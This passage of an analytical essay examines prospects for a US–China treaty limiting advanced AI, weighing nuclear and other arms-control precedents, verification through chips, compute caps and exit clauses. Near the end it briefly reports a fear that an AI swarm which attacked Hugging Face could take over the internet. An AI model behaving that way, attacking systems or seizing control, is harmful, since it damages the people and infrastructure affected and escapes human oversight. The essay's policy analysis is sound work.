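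These proposals would commit companies rather than states. Perplexity is also a poor measure for rival governments, because one would have to run the other's model to check a figure. The proposals do show that some of the companies a treaty would restrict might support such a treaty.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

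In 1986 American CFC producers accepted international limits partly because they faced possible national limits under the Clean Air Act. AI companies face no comparable federal law, so those that oppose limits have less reason to accept a treaty. Finke cites surveys suggesting that the American and British publics might support limits, but a treaty would still need 67 votes in the Senate.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

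Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms lead its development. They add that experts disagree about the danger and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Fujimoto and Benz, who use nuclear arms control as their model, accept several of these differences. They note that negotiations might take so long that the technology would have changed by the time an agreement was reached.

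Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the similarity is not close, because it gives analysts terms for describing rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history, but not for copying nuclear institutions.

Biological weapons are a better comparison than missiles for checking compliance with an AI agreement, because the equipment has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and a data centre can serve a bank or an army. Fermenters are common, but only a few companies can assemble the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, so AI is somewhat easier to monitor than biology for now. Monitoring will become harder as algorithms improve and chips spread.

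Private development also adds a step to verification. States would sign the treaty, but laboratories, cloud companies and chipmakers would carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets. A government could break the treaty without knowing it if one of its companies lied, whereas the Soviet and American governments knew how many missiles they had.

### From no limits to a full treaty

Some analysts, including several who spoke to ABC News after the September summit, think strong limits are out of reach while the rivalry lasts. Gray's followers would add that a treaty becomes possible only when it is no longer needed. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank's report on AI and arms control, offers a partial answer: states have sought mutual restraint even in total war. But the report's examples concern how states fought, whereas a cap on AI would limit what they build.

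Another response to rivalry is deterrence without a treaty. Hatz and Fujimoto and Benz both discuss a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Sabotage depends on detecting the rival's project in time, so the powers would still need a way to check on each other's AI work.

Others favour narrow deals. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. Daley examines a deal in which each country would tell the other before any training run above a certain size and let it monitor the run. Neither would have to stop training, but each would lose the chance to surprise the other, which makes sense only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. Fujimoto and Benz think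 it may be too early for arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a full treaty is necessary and technically possible. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above the risks governments accept elsewhere. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The treaty would therefore have to cover the world.

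Their draft counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep computing power worth more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites.
- Governments would ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

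The ceiling is low. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, respectively. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is nearly fifty times higher.

The proposal is stronger on chips than on research. Even for chips, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access in both countries, which is more than Moscow accepted before Gorbachev. Checking what scientists are thinking about would be more intrusive still, and no arms treaty of the past century has done it successfully. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could lead to leaks of sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They want it ready in case that changes and include a plan for introducing it in stages.

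None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which include the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, specifies the conditions under which its limits would have achieved their purpose and could end. For an agreement on advanced AI, Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The limit on computing would then rise in steps.

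A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the members would have time to respond. Russia faced a similar problem when its neighbours built missiles that the INF Treaty barred Russia from having.

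A planned exit would make signing easier, especially for the country in the lead. Finke admits that it would also let companies prepare for the end of the limits. Four months is more than half of the estimated American lead, so a country could give notice and be far ahead before the others recovered. The Washington treaty required two years' notice. New START had a fixed end date and expired with no replacement.

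### Forms that suit a time of rivalry

| Form of agreement | Closest precedent | Checking needed | Outlook while the rivalry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about accidents | US–Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Almost none | Good, though the details are missing |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Each government polices its own companies | Fair, but open-weight models are a problem |
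| Notice of large training runs | India–Pakistan missile-test notices, 1999 | Chip records, satellites | Possible if neither side expects a lasting lead |
| Promises about military use | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Very difficult | Good as promises, poor as limits |
| Cap on training runs | SALT I | Inspectors or reporting devices in chips | Poor |
| Halt to training and research | Atomic control plan, 1946 | Inspectors, interviews, ownership records | Very poor |

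The record favours agreements near the top of this table. During rivalry, governments have accepted warnings, rules aimed at third parties, and limits on things they could already see. They have refused inspectors inside their own weapons industries. A cap on training runs would resemble the limits they have accepted if satellites and sales records were enough to check it, but at present they probably are not.

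Whether an agreement is legally binding matters less at first than whether each side can check the other's compliance. SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty both influenced what governments did, although neither entered into force. But an informal deal like the October 2025 truce is easier to leave than a treaty.

Shallow agreements can become stricter, as the Montreal Protocol did. An AI notification system could let both governments test whether they can trust each other's figures on chips before either gives up anything important. But it might just as easily remain a substitute for limits, as the hotline would have been without the test ban.

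### What could change the odds

A serious incident is the most plausible cause of a sudden change. Hatz notes that the first atomic bombs briefly made very ambitious proposals respectable. The Cuban missile crisis had more practical results, partly because negotiators already had a draft of the partial test ban. A government frightened by an AI accident could act faster if engineers had already tested ways to monitor chips. Scientists spent two decades on the methods that the comprehensive test ban later adopted, and Daley argues that there is not that much time for AI.

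Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with faults similar to those of the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The attack did not persuade the White House to accept binding limits. A worse accident could make an agreement less likely if one government blamed the other for it or concluded that it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

New leaders could also matter, as Gorbachev did for missile inspections. The United States will have a new president in January 2029. Vaynman's statistics suggest that changes of leader make agreements between adversaries more likely, though a new president can also abandon existing ones.

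If governments wait for relations to improve, it might be too late for a limit based on chips. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring would become harder the longer governments delay, as hardware spreads and the supply chain loosens. American export controls may contribute to this by encouraging China to build its own chip industry. The United States could then no longer rely on its suppliers' sales records to estimate China's computing power.
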